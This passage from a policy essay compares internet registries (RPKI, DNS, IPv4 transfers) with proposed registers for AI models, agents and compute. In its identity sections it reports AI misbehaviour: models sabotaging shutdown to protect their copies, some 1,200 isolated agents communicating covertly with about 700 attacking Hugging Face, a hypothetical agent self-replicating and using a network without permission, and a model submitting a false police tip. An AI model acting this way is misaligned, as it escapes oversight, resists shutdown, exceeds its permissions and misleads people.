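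Tian and colleagues tested where traffic went from 1,811 networks to 2,764 IPv6 blocks that somebody had announced in breach of the records. Traffic went only to the invalid source in fewer than 10% of the tests where a legitimate route also existed, and in about a quarter of those where there was no other route. Operators seem more willing to enforce the records when enforcement doesn't cut anyone off.

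Errors in the records also do more damage now that carriers check them. On 3 January 2024 an intruder logged into the RIPE NCC account of Orange España, Spain's second-largest mobile operator, with the password "ripeadmin". APNIC's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* (2024) reports that the intruder began altering records at 09:28 UTC, with minor effects at first. At about 14:20 they published records that named the wrong network for two very large address blocks, which made over a thousand of the company's routes invalid. Carriers that check the records dropped those routes. Although nobody had touched the company's cables or routers, much of its network went offline until its engineers regained the account just before 18:00.

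RPKI still doesn't make anyone sign. A typical block with no record is visible from 595 of the monitoring routers, compared with 596 for a signed one. The system only catches networks that contradict a record. An AI register built the same way would expose a developer that passed its model off as somebody else's, but it would not affect one that didn't register.

To penalise address holders for not being listed, networks would have to reject every route announcement without a record, and today their customers would lose more than a quarter of the internet's routes as a result. Refusing to deal with the unlisted is practical only when almost everyone worth dealing with is listed. Reaching that point is easier for frontier AI than for addresses, since a handful of developers could all register within a month.

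### Striking off a name and a model

Suppose that at nine on a Monday morning Verisign deletes example.com, and a government office strikes an AI model off its register.

By five past nine, Verisign's servers are reporting that example.com does not exist. Customers whose resolvers have no stored answer get an error page. By ten, some of the baker's email has bounced, but many customers notice nothing, because their resolvers have stored the details of the baker's name servers and query them directly. Verisign lets resolvers keep this information for up to two days, so the failures spread through Monday and Tuesday. By nine on Wednesday, almost no one can reach the shop online, although the baker's web server has been running the whole time. The baker also can't receive password-reset messages for other accounts opened with that email address.

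A model removed from the register keeps answering questions, because the machines that run it never consult the register. Anyone who looks the model up will find no entry. The developer may eventually face legal penalties, but even New York's daily penalty for failing to file starts only after a hearing. If the weights are public, people who have downloaded them may never learn of the removal.

If Verisign instead deletes the developer's own .com name, customers who use the model through the developer's website lose access within the same two days. Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford and a trustee of the Internet Society, notes in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that for most people AI is an internet application they reach through a domain name or a phone app. The registries a hosted model depends on are therefore the ones for names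 and addresses.

Datysgeld thinks it is too late to control models that people run themselves. A home graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory can already do a wide range of legal and illegal tasks with open models, and copies sit on hard drives around the world. His argument is strong for small models. But his example of an open model that competes with the well-known companies' earlier products is a version of Qwen with 397 billion parameters. It takes up about 200 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter, a dozen times what such a card can hold. Most people who want to run a model that large for many users will have to rent machines, and the owners could ask them questions.

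### Who might refuse an unlisted model

Developers would have more reason to list their models on an AI register if companies they depend on refused to deal with unlisted ones. McKernon and colleagues wanted the law to require business customers to do this. They cite similar duties on pharmacies, on banks, which must verify who their customers are, and on American employers, who must check that new staff may work in the country. They argue that such duties spread enforcement across the market and need fewer officials, whereas tax enforcement, for example, is limited by how much auditors have time to check. The duty could start 6 to 12 months after the register opened, to give customers time to learn about it.

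The proposal has a gap because customers would only have to check models above the register's threshold, and they can't measure how much computation went into training. Like RPKI's "not found" result, a missing entry is ambiguous. It could mean that the developer broke the law or that the model was too small to need registering. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to give large clients a contractual guarantee either way. Those clients would still be relying on the developer's word, but they would have someone to sue. A public list of exempt models, or a register with a much lower threshold, would close more of the gap.

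McKernon and colleagues modelled their digital certificates for AI on website certificates. Much of the pressure on websites to get certificates comes from a few browser makers. Since July 2018, for example, Google's Chrome has labelled sites without an encrypted connection "Not secure", which gives even small shops a reason to get a certificate.

Judit Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2025) would use the domain name system itself to make AI developers depend on a registry. Developers increasingly offer powerful models through an application programming interface (API), a connection through which customers' software sends requests to the model. Bayer calls control over these connections an "artificial bottleneck". A new international organisation would license the APIs of high-risk models and, together with ICANN, create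 a domain ending for them, .aiapi. A developer that broke the organisation's principles could lose its place in the registry and its access keys, or appear on a public list of offenders.

If a name under .aiapi were deleted, software that sends requests to that address would begin to fail within hours. But the developer could offer the same model at a .com address, and its customers would only have to change a line in their settings. Access keys would give the registry no more control, because developers issue them and would have to cooperate in cancelling them. The ending .bank, which admits only verified banks, has been open since 2015, but most banks still don't use it. Bayer acknowledges that developers could use unregistered or cloned APIs, or run models in closed systems, and she relies partly on reputation to attract them. Like a plain register, her scheme would need customers who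 refuse to connect to anything outside it.

Several kinds of company could do the refusing, and their interests differ:

| Who checks | What a refusal would stop | What the checker gains | What the checker loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosts | Rented machines for training or running the model | Some protection if the model causes harm | Very large customers, and the privacy it promises them |
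| App stores | The model's phone app | A simple addition to reviews they already do | Commission, while users move to the website |
| Payment firms | Subscriptions and usage fees | Less risk of handling money from unlawful sales | Transaction fees |
| Large customers | Sales to businesses and governments | A known company that answers for the model | The choice of an unlisted model that may be cheaper |
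| Websites | Visits by AI agents | Fewer anonymous bots | Orders from customers who send an agent to shop |

Large customers are the most likely to check whether a model is registered. A hospital or bank already questions its suppliers, searching the registry takes minutes, and the customer gives up little by choosing only registered models if all the leading ones are listed. A government can also tell its own departments to buy only registered models without imposing a duty on anyone else.

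Cloud hosts have the most power over developers, but they also have a conflict of interest, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft all build models or own stakes in companies that do. They could use a register against competitors or overlook a partner's missing entry. Websites can't see which model is behind a visitor, so they would first need a reliable naming system for agents.

A company that checks the registry when its competitors don't also risks losing business to them. Network operators had the same problem, and 15 years after the first RPKI certificates, only about a quarter of the measuring points are protected. A legal duty to check would put all competitors in the same position. For AI, it would probably have to come early, because voluntary checking at the pace of RPKI would leave most of the market unchecked until around 2040.

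### "One world, one AI"

Mok's March 2026 article replied to McElroy, who had asked readers what AI governance could learn from internet governance. Mok credits the internet's arrangements to an unusual moment when the American government wanted to hand over the administration of names and addresses, and people shared an ambition for "one world, one Internet". He asks whether any sane person today wants "one world, one AI". Users want competing models, and most governments see an AI industry of their own as a way to protect their independence, language and culture. He adds that ICANN can charge for names because each must be unique, and that this income pays for its open meetings as well as its technical work.

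One list of models would be compatible with any number of rival models, so the slogan proves less than it seems to. Nobody wants a single website either, and a single DNS root serves hundreds of millions of names.

Mok's comparison does show why a single list is unlikely. People accepted one root because they wanted to reach one another, which would have been harder if example.com had two holders. Two AI models with the same name can both run, and a model in France can work without connecting to one in Korea. Without that common need, governments will keep separate registers, and a developer that one country removes from its register may still sell in another.

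In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, Sophia Bekele accused Mok of leaving out more than a dozen cases brought against ICANN under its independent review process. She thought he was presenting ICANN as a model. Mok replied that his answer to whether ICANN was a model was "no". He wanted to carry over its bottom-up decision-making, with a place for civil society from the start.

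Other veterans discussed the question in *FW*, a mailing-list thread opened by Crépin-Leblond (2026). Alejandro Pisanty, of Mexico's national university, agreed that AI has no central point of control like the domain name system's, but added "not yet at least!" His qualification is fair, because the root became a central point only when resolver operators settled on it, and a few cloud hosts or app stores could gain a similar position in AI.

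Datysgeld grants that governments can put pressure on chip supply, mainstream distribution and their own purchasing, but he thinks this mostly decides "who can operate at scale through official channels". McElroy answered that he had mainstream AI in mind. A register of frontier developers would also deal mostly with mainstream AI.

The objections rule out a private global registry that developers obey simply because it keeps the list, and any control over copies people have already downloaded. National registers that large customers and hosts must consult remain possible. An unlisted developer could then lose most of its lawful sales in that country, even though its model would still run.

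## Identifiers: what counts as one model, deployment or agent

A hospital that buys only registered models has to look each one up, so it and the registry must use the same identifier for the same thing. Domain names are good identifiers because software can match them by comparing characters, ignoring capitalization, and each name has only one holder at a time. A name also stays useful when the things behind it change. If a bakery moves example.com to a new server, or its owner sells the shop and the name together, customers still type the same address.

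The drawback of this durability is that a domain name leads to its current holder, who may not be the person customers trusted last year. If the baker sells the name to a fraudster, customers who still type the same address will reach the fraudster.

AI products have labels too, but most of them work less well:

| What someone might register | Exact label | One holder | Survives change |
|---|---|---|---|
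| A model | A product name, which may cover several sets of weights | Usually the developer | The name does, even if the model behind it is quite different |
| A version | A number or date, if the developer gives one | The developer, unless anyone can download it | No, because a changed version is a new version |
| A deployment | Often a web address | Whoever operates it | Yes, if the address stays the same |
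| An agent | None, unless somebody assigns one | Often unclear | Many agents end within seconds |

A deployment comes closest to having the virtues of a domain name, largely because it usually has one.

### One model, counted four ways

Suppose a developer called Northfield trains a model, Heron 1.0, and later updates it to 1.1 and then 1.2. Northfield sells all three versions through its own website and two cloud companies. An insurer fine-tunes version 1.2, training it a little further on the insurer's own data, and offers the result to its customers. Northfield also trains a smaller model, Heron Mini, from scratch and lets anyone download it. Other people retrain Mini in 40 different ways and offer five of the results as online services.

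| Rule | Entries | What the registry lists |
|---|---|---|
| By developer | 1 | Northfield |
| By training run | 2 | Heron and Heron Mini |
| By weight fingerprint | 45 | Three versions of Heron, the insurer's version, Mini and its 40 offshoots |
| By service | 9 | Three sellers of Heron, the insurer's service and the strangers' five |

Even these counts depend on how "developer" and "training run" are defined. There could be 42 developers if anyone who retrains a model counts as one, and there are 45 training runs if every later round of training is included.

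A list of developers, like New York's, is the easiest to keep, but the hospital can't use it to learn anything about Heron. Counting by training run fits laws that define frontier models by the computation used to train them. However, only Northfield sees its training runs, and a single entry for Heron would leave the hospital unsure whether the safety tests on file were for version 1.0 or 1.2. Counting by service matches what customers use, but it misses models that a developer uses only in-house and downloaded copies that people run themselves.

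A fingerprint, or hash, looks like the most precise identifier. It is a number that software computes from a file. The most common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 binary digits, usually written as 64 letters and numerals. Changing one binary digit anywhere in the file flips about half of the digits in the fingerprint. For example, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

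A large model's weights are stored in one or more files containing hundreds of billions of numbers. If someone changes one number from 0.0131 to 0.0132, the model will almost certainly behave as before, but its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the files, will look unrelated to the old one. Hashes work this way because people use them to detect tampering. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but hashes can't show how similar two different models are.

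Ordinary handling also changes the fingerprint. Cloud companies sometimes compress a model's weights to suit their chips. If both of Northfield's clouds did this to all three versions of Heron, the count would rise from 45 to 51, even though Heron had no further training. Anyone could evade a ban on a particular fingerprint by changing a single weight.

The hospital can't compute Heron's fingerprint in any case, because it uses the model over the internet and never has the file. Fingerprints are most useful to people who download a model and want to confirm that it is the one in the register. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes how AGNTCY, an open-source project, names each record in its directory by the record's SHA-256 fingerprint, so users can check a copy without trusting the server that sent it. Publishers can also add readable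 names.

The best rule for models is probably to give each large training run one entry, list its versions under that entry, and link each service to a version. Domain names work similarly. Verisign keeps one entry for example.com, and its holder can create orders.example.com and as many other names under that domain as needed. McKernon and colleagues' proposal to group related models into families would fit this arrangement.

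The registry would still need a rule for altered models. The insurer could simply state that its service uses a version of Heron 1.2. The rule could exempt strangers who retrain Mini on a home computer, but require anyone who retrains a model with a great deal of computation to register separately. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set such a threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model.

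### Telling agents apart

Agents are harder to count than models because one model can run as thousands of agents at once. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a phone owner who lets a Claude agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends cheap Qwen agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the route.

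The 18 Claudes could count as one agent, since they began as identical copies, or as 18, since each had its own task. Arbel and colleagues list several other difficulties. Agents built on different companies' models can work together closely. An agent's weights, instructions and memory can all change until nothing of the original is left. A copy may include the original's memory or only its weights, which leaves open whether it is the same agent. People have to infer an agent's goals from what it does. An agent also has no body to identify it by. A single conversation can move between data centres and continents in the middle of a sentence, as they note in their summary, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

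Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AIs. "Thin" identity connects each action of an AI to a person or company who can answer for it. "Thick" identity sorts AIs into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a court could penalise the right one. They think thick identity is necessary because owners often can't predict or watch everything their agents do, just as an employer can't prevent every crime by an employee.

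They explain the sorting with twins called Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, then Betty has no reason to behave. If each twin is equally happy whichever of them succeeds, punishing one achieves little, and the law has to treat them as a single agent. The number of agents therefore depends on what they want.

Little is known about how this applies to AIs. In an experiment by Palisade Research, models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown, and those that did so sabotaged it more often when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies, but the models may just have been responding to a more dramatic prompt.

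One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. A national registry would list each A-corp's owners and its public keys, which are numbers that anyone can use to check its digital signatures. When an agent made an offer, it would sign with the matching secret key, and the other side could check the signature against the registry in a fraction of a second. The registry could also show an agent's limits, such as spending no more than $10,000 before a certain date. If an action lacked a valid signature, the law would not treat it as the A-corp's.

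The registry would not have to decide how many agents there are, because an A-corp has one entry whether it runs on one agent or a million, just as example.com has one entry however many servers its owner uses. This would work well for thin identity, and it would require little more than a company register with keys attached.

The case for thick identity is more speculative. Arbel and colleagues predict that the AIs in charge of an A-corp will share its keys only with AIs that have the same goals, because others might waste its money. A-corps that share keys with the wrong AIs would go bankrupt, and those that survive would each behave like one coherent agent. Nobody has tested this, and plenty of human companies survive for decades with departments that work against each other. An owner could also put a risky agent into an A-corp with almost no assets, which would leave the agent's victims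 with little to collect.

Another disagreement is over whether registration must be compulsory. Arbel and colleagues think it must, because some people have no chance to check an AI's credentials, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, and others, such as money launderers, would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They would require AIs that act in public to do so through registered A-corps, and would require businesses to check that the AIs they deal with are registered. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the AI caused.

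Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, expects voluntary registration to go much further. He proposes three tiers:

- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration records defined details about the agent and gives its owner legal protections, including limited liability.
- Full registration also requires a surety bond, which pays victims if the owner doesn't, and a contract for settling disputes that both people and software can read.

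Insurers could use the records to price the risk, and the cheaper cover would attract more owners without a government mandate. Limited liability would attract honest businesses but not a fraudster who plans to vanish, so Arbel and colleagues have the better argument about the worst cases. Werbach's bond is a good solution for an A-corp with no money, because the money must be put up before anything goes wrong. A legislature could require basic registration from everyone and full registration from agents that handle large sums.

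Registration doesn't have to reveal owners' identities to everyone they deal with. A proposal published in AI Frontiers would have a neutral third party hold the owner's details and release them only through a legal process. Arbel and colleagues compare their version to a credit card, where the shop sees that the card is valid and the bank knows whose it is.

### Agent Name Service

Engineers who build naming systems for agents have mostly avoided defining what an agent is. They instead name the place where an agent can be reached, which lets them reuse domain names and website certificates.

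The Agent Name Service (ANS) began with longer names. In *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) proposed names with six parts: the communication protocol, the agent, its main capability, its provider, its version and any extra details. Their example for a translation agent was a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa. They recommended that an authority similar to ICANN register the agent, capability and provider parts, since two companies might both call themselves AcmeCorp. Such a name also goes out of date if the agent's main use changes.

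Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, cut the name to three parts: a fixed prefix, a version number and a domain name. An agent that takes the baker's orders might be ans://v1.0.0.orders.example.com. Since example.com already has a single holder, the new design doesn't need another ICANN. Registration works like this:

1. The baker sends the domain name, the version number, the agent's web address and a request for a certificate to a registration authority, such as GoDaddy.
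2. The authority asks the baker to publish a random code on the website or in the domain's records, which only someone who controls the domain can do.
3. The authority obtains an ordinary website certificate for orders.example.com, unless the baker already has one, and an identity certificate for the full name, including the version.
4. The authority adds the registration to a public log. If anybody later altered or removed the entry, outsiders could detect it.
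5. The authority sends the certificates to the baker, who publishes records under the domain that point to the log entry.

A flour supplier's agent can then choose how strictly to check the baker's agent, and it doesn't need an account with the authority to do so. It can rely on the website certificate alone, as a browser does. For more assurance, it can compare that certificate with a fingerprint in the domain's signed records, and then look up the registration in the log.

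ANS requires a new version number and registration for every change to the agent's software or settings. If the baker fixes the agent once a week, it will have 52 names in a year, though a software kit reduces each registration to one command. The agent's reputation can stay with the domain name across these versions. If someone else takes over the domain, the authority must withdraw the old registration when it finds out. ANS registrations are deliberately less durable than domain names, which makes it harder for a fraudster to take over the baker's reputation.

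The log contains only what the baker declared, so it doesn't show whether the declared version is the one now running. Courtney and colleagues leave this gap for future work. The baker may not know which version is running either. If the agent relies on Heron and Northfield updates Heron overnight, the agent may behave differently although the baker has changed nothing.

ANS also doesn't fully solve the problem that Courtney and colleagues use to introduce it. In their example, a company's payment agent has to send $50,000 to a supplier, and an impostor has set up a domain that resembles the supplier's and has a valid website certificate. Because the impostor controls that domain, it could also pass the ANS check and get a log entry. To detect the impostor, the payment agent would need to know the supplier's real domain name in advance or see proof of the supplier's legal identity, which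 ANS makes optional.

Registration would still be useful after a fraud. *ANS* (Bladel, 2026), a GoDaddy presentation to a meeting of ICANN's contracted registries and registrars, describes a family whose booking agent takes their money and disappears. If the agent had been registered in ANS, the family could give the police its domain name, and the police could ask the registrar who paid for the name.

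Bladel cites an estimate of more than 1 billion agents on the internet by 2030. The ANS draft sets a target of 1,000 registrations an hour for a registration authority. At that rate, one authority would need about 114 years to register a billion agents, even without any updates. Many authorities could share the work, but short-lived agents would still be a problem. The draft's target is to process a registration within about two minutes, and many of the helpers that an agent creates finish before then. ANS therefore suits agents that stay at one address, and one entry may stand for many agents behind it.

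GoDaddy already runs an ANS registry, which anyone can search through its *Discover Verified AI Agents* page, though the page doesn't show how many agents are registered. Business customers can also register agents from within MuleSoft's software, according to MuleSoft's *Register Agents with GoDaddy ANS*. On 23 June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, announced plans to launch ANS as an open standard. Early supporters include Cloudflare, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Converge Digest. The design allows any organisation to run a registration authority, but GoDaddy, itself a large registrar, currently both checks the domains and keeps the log. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that one operator in both roles could forge entries, and they propose that the operator regularly publish summaries of the log on an independent ledger.

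A related project, DNS-AID, helps software find agents. Each domain's owner publishes records about its own agents, so nobody has to run a central list. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched the project on 27 May, with GoDaddy and Cloudflare among its first members. Techzine's *Infoblox and GoDaddy to identify AI agents via DNS* presents DNS-AID and ANS as complementary, the first for discovery and the second for identity.

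### NANDA and OpenAgenet

Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DNS*, think that domain name records change too slowly for agents that may move to a new server every few seconds. Their NANDA index, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), keeps the name apart from everything that changes. A lookup has four steps:

1. The supplier's software looks up a name, such as @company:shop, in the index.
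2. The index returns a signed record of no more than 120 bytes, which gives the location of a longer document called AgentFacts.
3. The software downloads the AgentFacts, which list the agent's abilities and current network addresses, and checks who signed them.
4. It connects to one of the addresses, which may be valid for six hours or for only 30 seconds.

The baker could move or improve an agent every day without changing its name or its entry in the index. How much a customer can trust the description depends on who signed it. The signer might be a company, an industry group or a certifier.

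Raskar and colleagues call the index a "quilt" of registries. An individual can register an agent directly. A company can list its agents one by one, or enter only the address of its own store and keep control of everything inside. One entry could stand for a single agent or for every agent a large software company sells, so the number of entries would not show how many agents exist. Raskar and colleagues accept that the index will have poorer information about agents that companies control closely.

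NANDA is less mature than ANS. Its designers have built prototypes of some parts, but the 2025 paper only partly specifies rapid address changes and private lookups. Figures such as 10,000 updates a second are design goals. Singh and colleagues, several of whom helped to design NANDA, report that businesses have tried it.

OpenAgenet resembles ICANN's arrangement more closely, because a central body authorises the registrars. Xu (2026), in *OpenAgenet*, published the full design in November. He works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. The process is as follows:

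1. An agent's owner creates an identifier and a pair of keys on its own computer.
2. The owner sends a signed description of the agent to an authorised registrar. The registrar checks that the owner controls the identifier and issues a registration credential.
3. The registrar passes the entry to the Root platform, which checks both the entry and the registrar's authorisation, then issues a proof of publication.
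4. Authorised discovery services copy the entry so that people and software can search for it.
5. Anyone who wants to use the agent can check the proofs first.

The Root platform has a bigger role than ICANN because it verifies and distributes individual entries, which ICANN leaves to registries such as Verisign. Tools and packages of skills can have their own identifiers, so an agent with four tools might need five entries. An agent keeps its identifier when it is updated, whereas ANS would give it a new name.

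| System | What one entry stands for | After an update | Who governs it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | One version of an agent at one domain name | New name | GoDaddy runs the registry; the Linux Foundation plans to host the standard | In commercial use |
| NANDA | An agent or a company's whole store | Same name, new AgentFacts | A research project led from MIT | Prototype |
| OpenAgenet | An agent, a tool or a package of skills | Same identifier, new version | A Root platform that authorises registrars | Reference software and early deployment |

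Xu describes OpenAgenet as an evolving design and lists coordination between several roots as unfinished work. This gap could be a serious obstacle outside China. If another country set up its own Root platform, the operators of the two platforms would have to agree on which registrars to trust. ANS avoids this problem because nearly everyone already accepts the same root for domain names.

### Standards bodies and the .agent ending

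The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has received several other proposals for agent identity in 2026. Anyone may submit a draft, and drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them, so a draft's existence doesn't mean the IETF supports it. The ANS text is also such a draft and expires on 15 October 2026.

The IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026) copies the division of work between ICANN, Verisign and the registrars. It would tie each identity to a physical security device, so that somebody who wanted a thousand fake agents would have to buy a thousand devices. A later version of the draft requires a separate device for each identity only at its two highest levels of assurance and accepts software alone at the lowest. Requiring a device for each identity makes identities scarce, which helps against fraud, but a company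 that runs a million short-lived agents could hardly do this for each of them.

*Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals* (Morrison, 2026) proposes letting an agent with no human or organisation behind it pay to register itself. This would defeat the purpose of thin identity, since a victim who looked up the agent would find nobody to sue. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* would put agents' identifiers on a blockchain instead of under domain names.

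Courtney and colleagues believe that regulators are heading towards compulsory agent identity, but their evidence is weak. They cite the EU AI Act's rule that people must be told when they are dealing with an AI, which a chatbot can follow without a registered name. They also cite a request for public comments on securing agents, which the AI centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in early 2026, but the request doesn't commit NIST to any action.

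The most relevant development at ICANN is the contest for a new domain ending, .agent. Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair from 1998 to 2000, supports a bid by the Agent Community Foundation and discloses that she advises it. The foundation wants .agent to be as selective as .edu, which admits only educational institutions. Owners who registered an agent would have to meet rules on openness and liability. Dyson would also require them to carry liability insurance, because she trusts an insurer with money at stake more than a marketing firm.

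Dyson disagrees with Arbel and colleagues about whom to hold responsible. She argues that accountability has to reach people who can suffer consequences, because an AI can't go to jail and doesn't fear death. Holding those people accountable requires only thin identity. She calls ICANN "pretty laissez-faire" and doesn't regard it as a regulator, but an individual registry can set strict rules for its own domain ending.

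The foundation planned to apply as a community because, if successful, it would avoid an auction it couldn't afford. The application alone would cost at least $500,000. Hugging Face, Oracle and Alibaba Cloud backed the bid, but OpenAI and the other biggest developers had not signed on when Dyson wrote. She named Vercel, which makes AI tools, and Unstoppable Domains, a crypto company, as likely rivals in an auction. Applications were due on 12 August 2026, and she expected a decision in 2027.

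Insurance would make .agent more useful than an ordinary ending, because a customer would know that somebody had agreed to pay for certain kinds of harm. But owners could avoid the expense by staying at .com, and Bayer's plan for .aiapi has the same weakness. Dyson expects .agent to serve mainly individuals and small businesses, since large customers will have their own contracts with suppliers.

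### Two incidents from July 2026

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

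A register of public deployments would have missed all 1,200 copies of the model, because OpenAI was running them internally. ANS or a .agent registry would have missed them too, because owners use those for agents they want others to find. A register of developers would have listed OpenAI, and a register of training runs might have listed the model, but neither would have shown that 1,200 copies were running together.

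It isn't clear how many agents there were in the thick sense. The 700 attackers may have shared a goal, while the other 500 or so exchanged messages without joining in. California didn't have to settle this before suing OpenAI on 16 November. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, report that the state accuses the company of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. They argue that technical credentials can't establish who is legally responsible for an agent, but here the state knew whom to sue because OpenAI was running all the agents.

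In the other incident, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent one made-up tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

The model's name would not have helped the police much, since many people and companies use Claude Haiku 4.5. They needed to know who was running it, which in this case was Anthropic. The police could have learned this within seconds from an identity certificate, but a web form made for people has no field for one, and tip lines often promise anonymity. Anthropic could have found the tip sooner by checking its own records of what the model had done online. Requiring operators to keep such records and review them promptly would probably have helped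 the police more than any registry.

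## Compute as a resource to be registered

Because models and agents are so hard to count, some researchers would instead register compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, makes the case for this. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, large clusters are hard to hide, and very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns.

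Like AI chips, IPv4 addresses are scarce, countable and come from very few sources. They have already run short, which makes them the best guide to how a chip register might fare.

### From free addresses to a market

When the regional internet registries (RIRs) still gave out addresses according to need, a provider that wanted a second block typically had to prove that it was using about 80% of its first and explain its plans for the new one. It paid a membership fee but nothing for the addresses themselves.

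The earliest holders of IPv4 addresses faced much looser rules, and their advantage has lasted. The United States has 43.7% of all allocated addresses, or 4.7 per resident, while India has 0.03 per resident, according to APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026).

The regional Internet registries (RIRs) have few IPv4 addresses left to hand out. According to the NRO's *Internet Number Resource Status Report* (2026), APNIC had about 3 million free addresses at the end of June 2026, AFRINIC had about 650,000, and the other three RIRs had almost none. The RIRs therefore let holders sell their addresses. They hoped a market would bring idle addresses into use, and they wanted sales to appear in their records. An RIR doesn't set the price or handle the money.

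IPv4 addresses sold for just under $10 each before 2016 and for $45 to $60 at the end of 2021. The average for the first half of 2026 was $20.04, according to Ipregistry's *The IPv4 Market at Mid-2026* (2026). At that price, the smallest block that other networks will generally accept, 256 addresses, costs about $5,130. *IPv4 Market Aug 2026* (Akdeniz, 2026) gives a similar average of $20.30 for August.

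Large buyers pay much less. CircleID's *IPv4 Market in H1 2026* (2026), the source of the $20.04 figure, values 5.0 million addresses at $58.5 million in total, or under $12 each.

Ipregistry reports that 29.7 million addresses were transferred in the first half of 2026. Annual totals differ by source, even though the RIRs publish their transfer logs. For 2025, APNIC counts 33.4 million and Ipregistry 58.1 million.

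The market has brought fewer idle addresses into use than the RIRs hoped. The biggest drops in idle addresses came when two large holders began announcing addresses they already had. The US Defense Department announced more than 100 million in 2021, and Amazon announced about 81 million in December 2024. Between 2019 and 2021, some holders also exploited the old test of need by obtaining new addresses from an RIR, keeping them for the required two years and then selling them.

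Buyers also prefer the registry with the easiest rules. RIPE NCC, the European registry, has a flat fee and doesn't require buyers to show that they need the addresses, and Paulius Judickas, of the leasing company IPXO, thinks this is why addresses move there. About two thirds of the addresses transferred in 2025 went to RIPE NCC's region.

A network can also rent addresses. At the going rate of $0.59 per address per month, 256 addresses cost about $151 a month, and renting is cheaper than buying for the first 34 months. Leases are private contracts, so the public records usually show the owner and not the tenant. The analysis in *WHEREIS* (Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser, 2026) uses an estimate that holders lease out 4.1% of all IPv4 address space.

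RIPE NCC permits address leasing, ARIN tolerates it, and the other three RIRs prohibit it, according to a 2025 summary by Judickas. These bans are hard to enforce. An employee of one RIR told Beverly and colleagues that staff check applicants before allocating addresses, but afterwards investigate only if someone complains.

### African addresses outside Africa

AFRINIC has the strictest location rules. Its members must have a legal presence in the region and keep their equipment there, and they may use addresses elsewhere only for connections back to Africa. APNIC and RIPE NCC let members use addresses anywhere.

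Outsiders can test compliance by timing replies, since a signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a machine in Frankfurt sends a message to an address and the round trip takes 8 milliseconds, the machine that replied is at most 800 kilometres away. Tunis is nearly 1,500 kilometres from Frankfurt, so that machine can't be in Africa. A slow reply doesn't show where the machine is, because it could come from Lagos or from a congested network in Frankfurt.

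IPinfo, a company that sells location data, sends such messages from more than 1,400 points in over 170 countries, according to its *ProbeNet*. On 24 October 2026 it detected 461,393 AFRINIC addresses outside AFRINIC's region. *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa*, by the consultant Emmanuel Vitus in CircleID, reports that 375,808 of these, or 81%, were in blocks allocated to one company, Cloud Innovation. Cloud Innovation has been fighting AFRINIC in court since the registry tried to take its addresses back.

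The 81% is Cloud Innovation's share of the addresses that IPinfo detected outside Africa, which are only about 0.4% of the 121 million that AFRINIC manages. Cloud Innovation holds roughly 6.2 million addresses, so IPinfo detected about 6% of them outside Africa. The others may be in Africa, unused, or on machines that don't respond.

The method also locates machines, not the people they serve, and a server in Hong Kong might legitimately connect customers in Dakar. IPinfo's representative told network operators on the NANOG (2026) mailing list that when its results conflict with an operator's own account, the reason is often that an address is shared or announced from several places at once. Vitus accepts that the figures justify asking Cloud Innovation for an explanation but don't prove a breach of contract.

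Beverly and colleagues, one of whom works at IPinfo, give a better idea of how often such a detection means a broken rule. They tested 7,208 AFRINIC blocks in December 2024 and found about 2% in another region. AFRINIC's staff reviewed 106 of the suspicious blocks and judged that 77 broke the rules and 19 were acceptable. They couldn't classify the other 10. A detection is a good reason to investigate, but at least 18% of these had an innocent explanation.

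Measuring from more places detects far more address blocks outside their expected region. Beverly and colleagues measured each address from 20 places, using a public network of volunteers' devices. A commercial network with over 800 servers tested many of the same blocks. Together, the networks detected 777 such IPv4 blocks, of which the volunteers' devices had detected only about a quarter.

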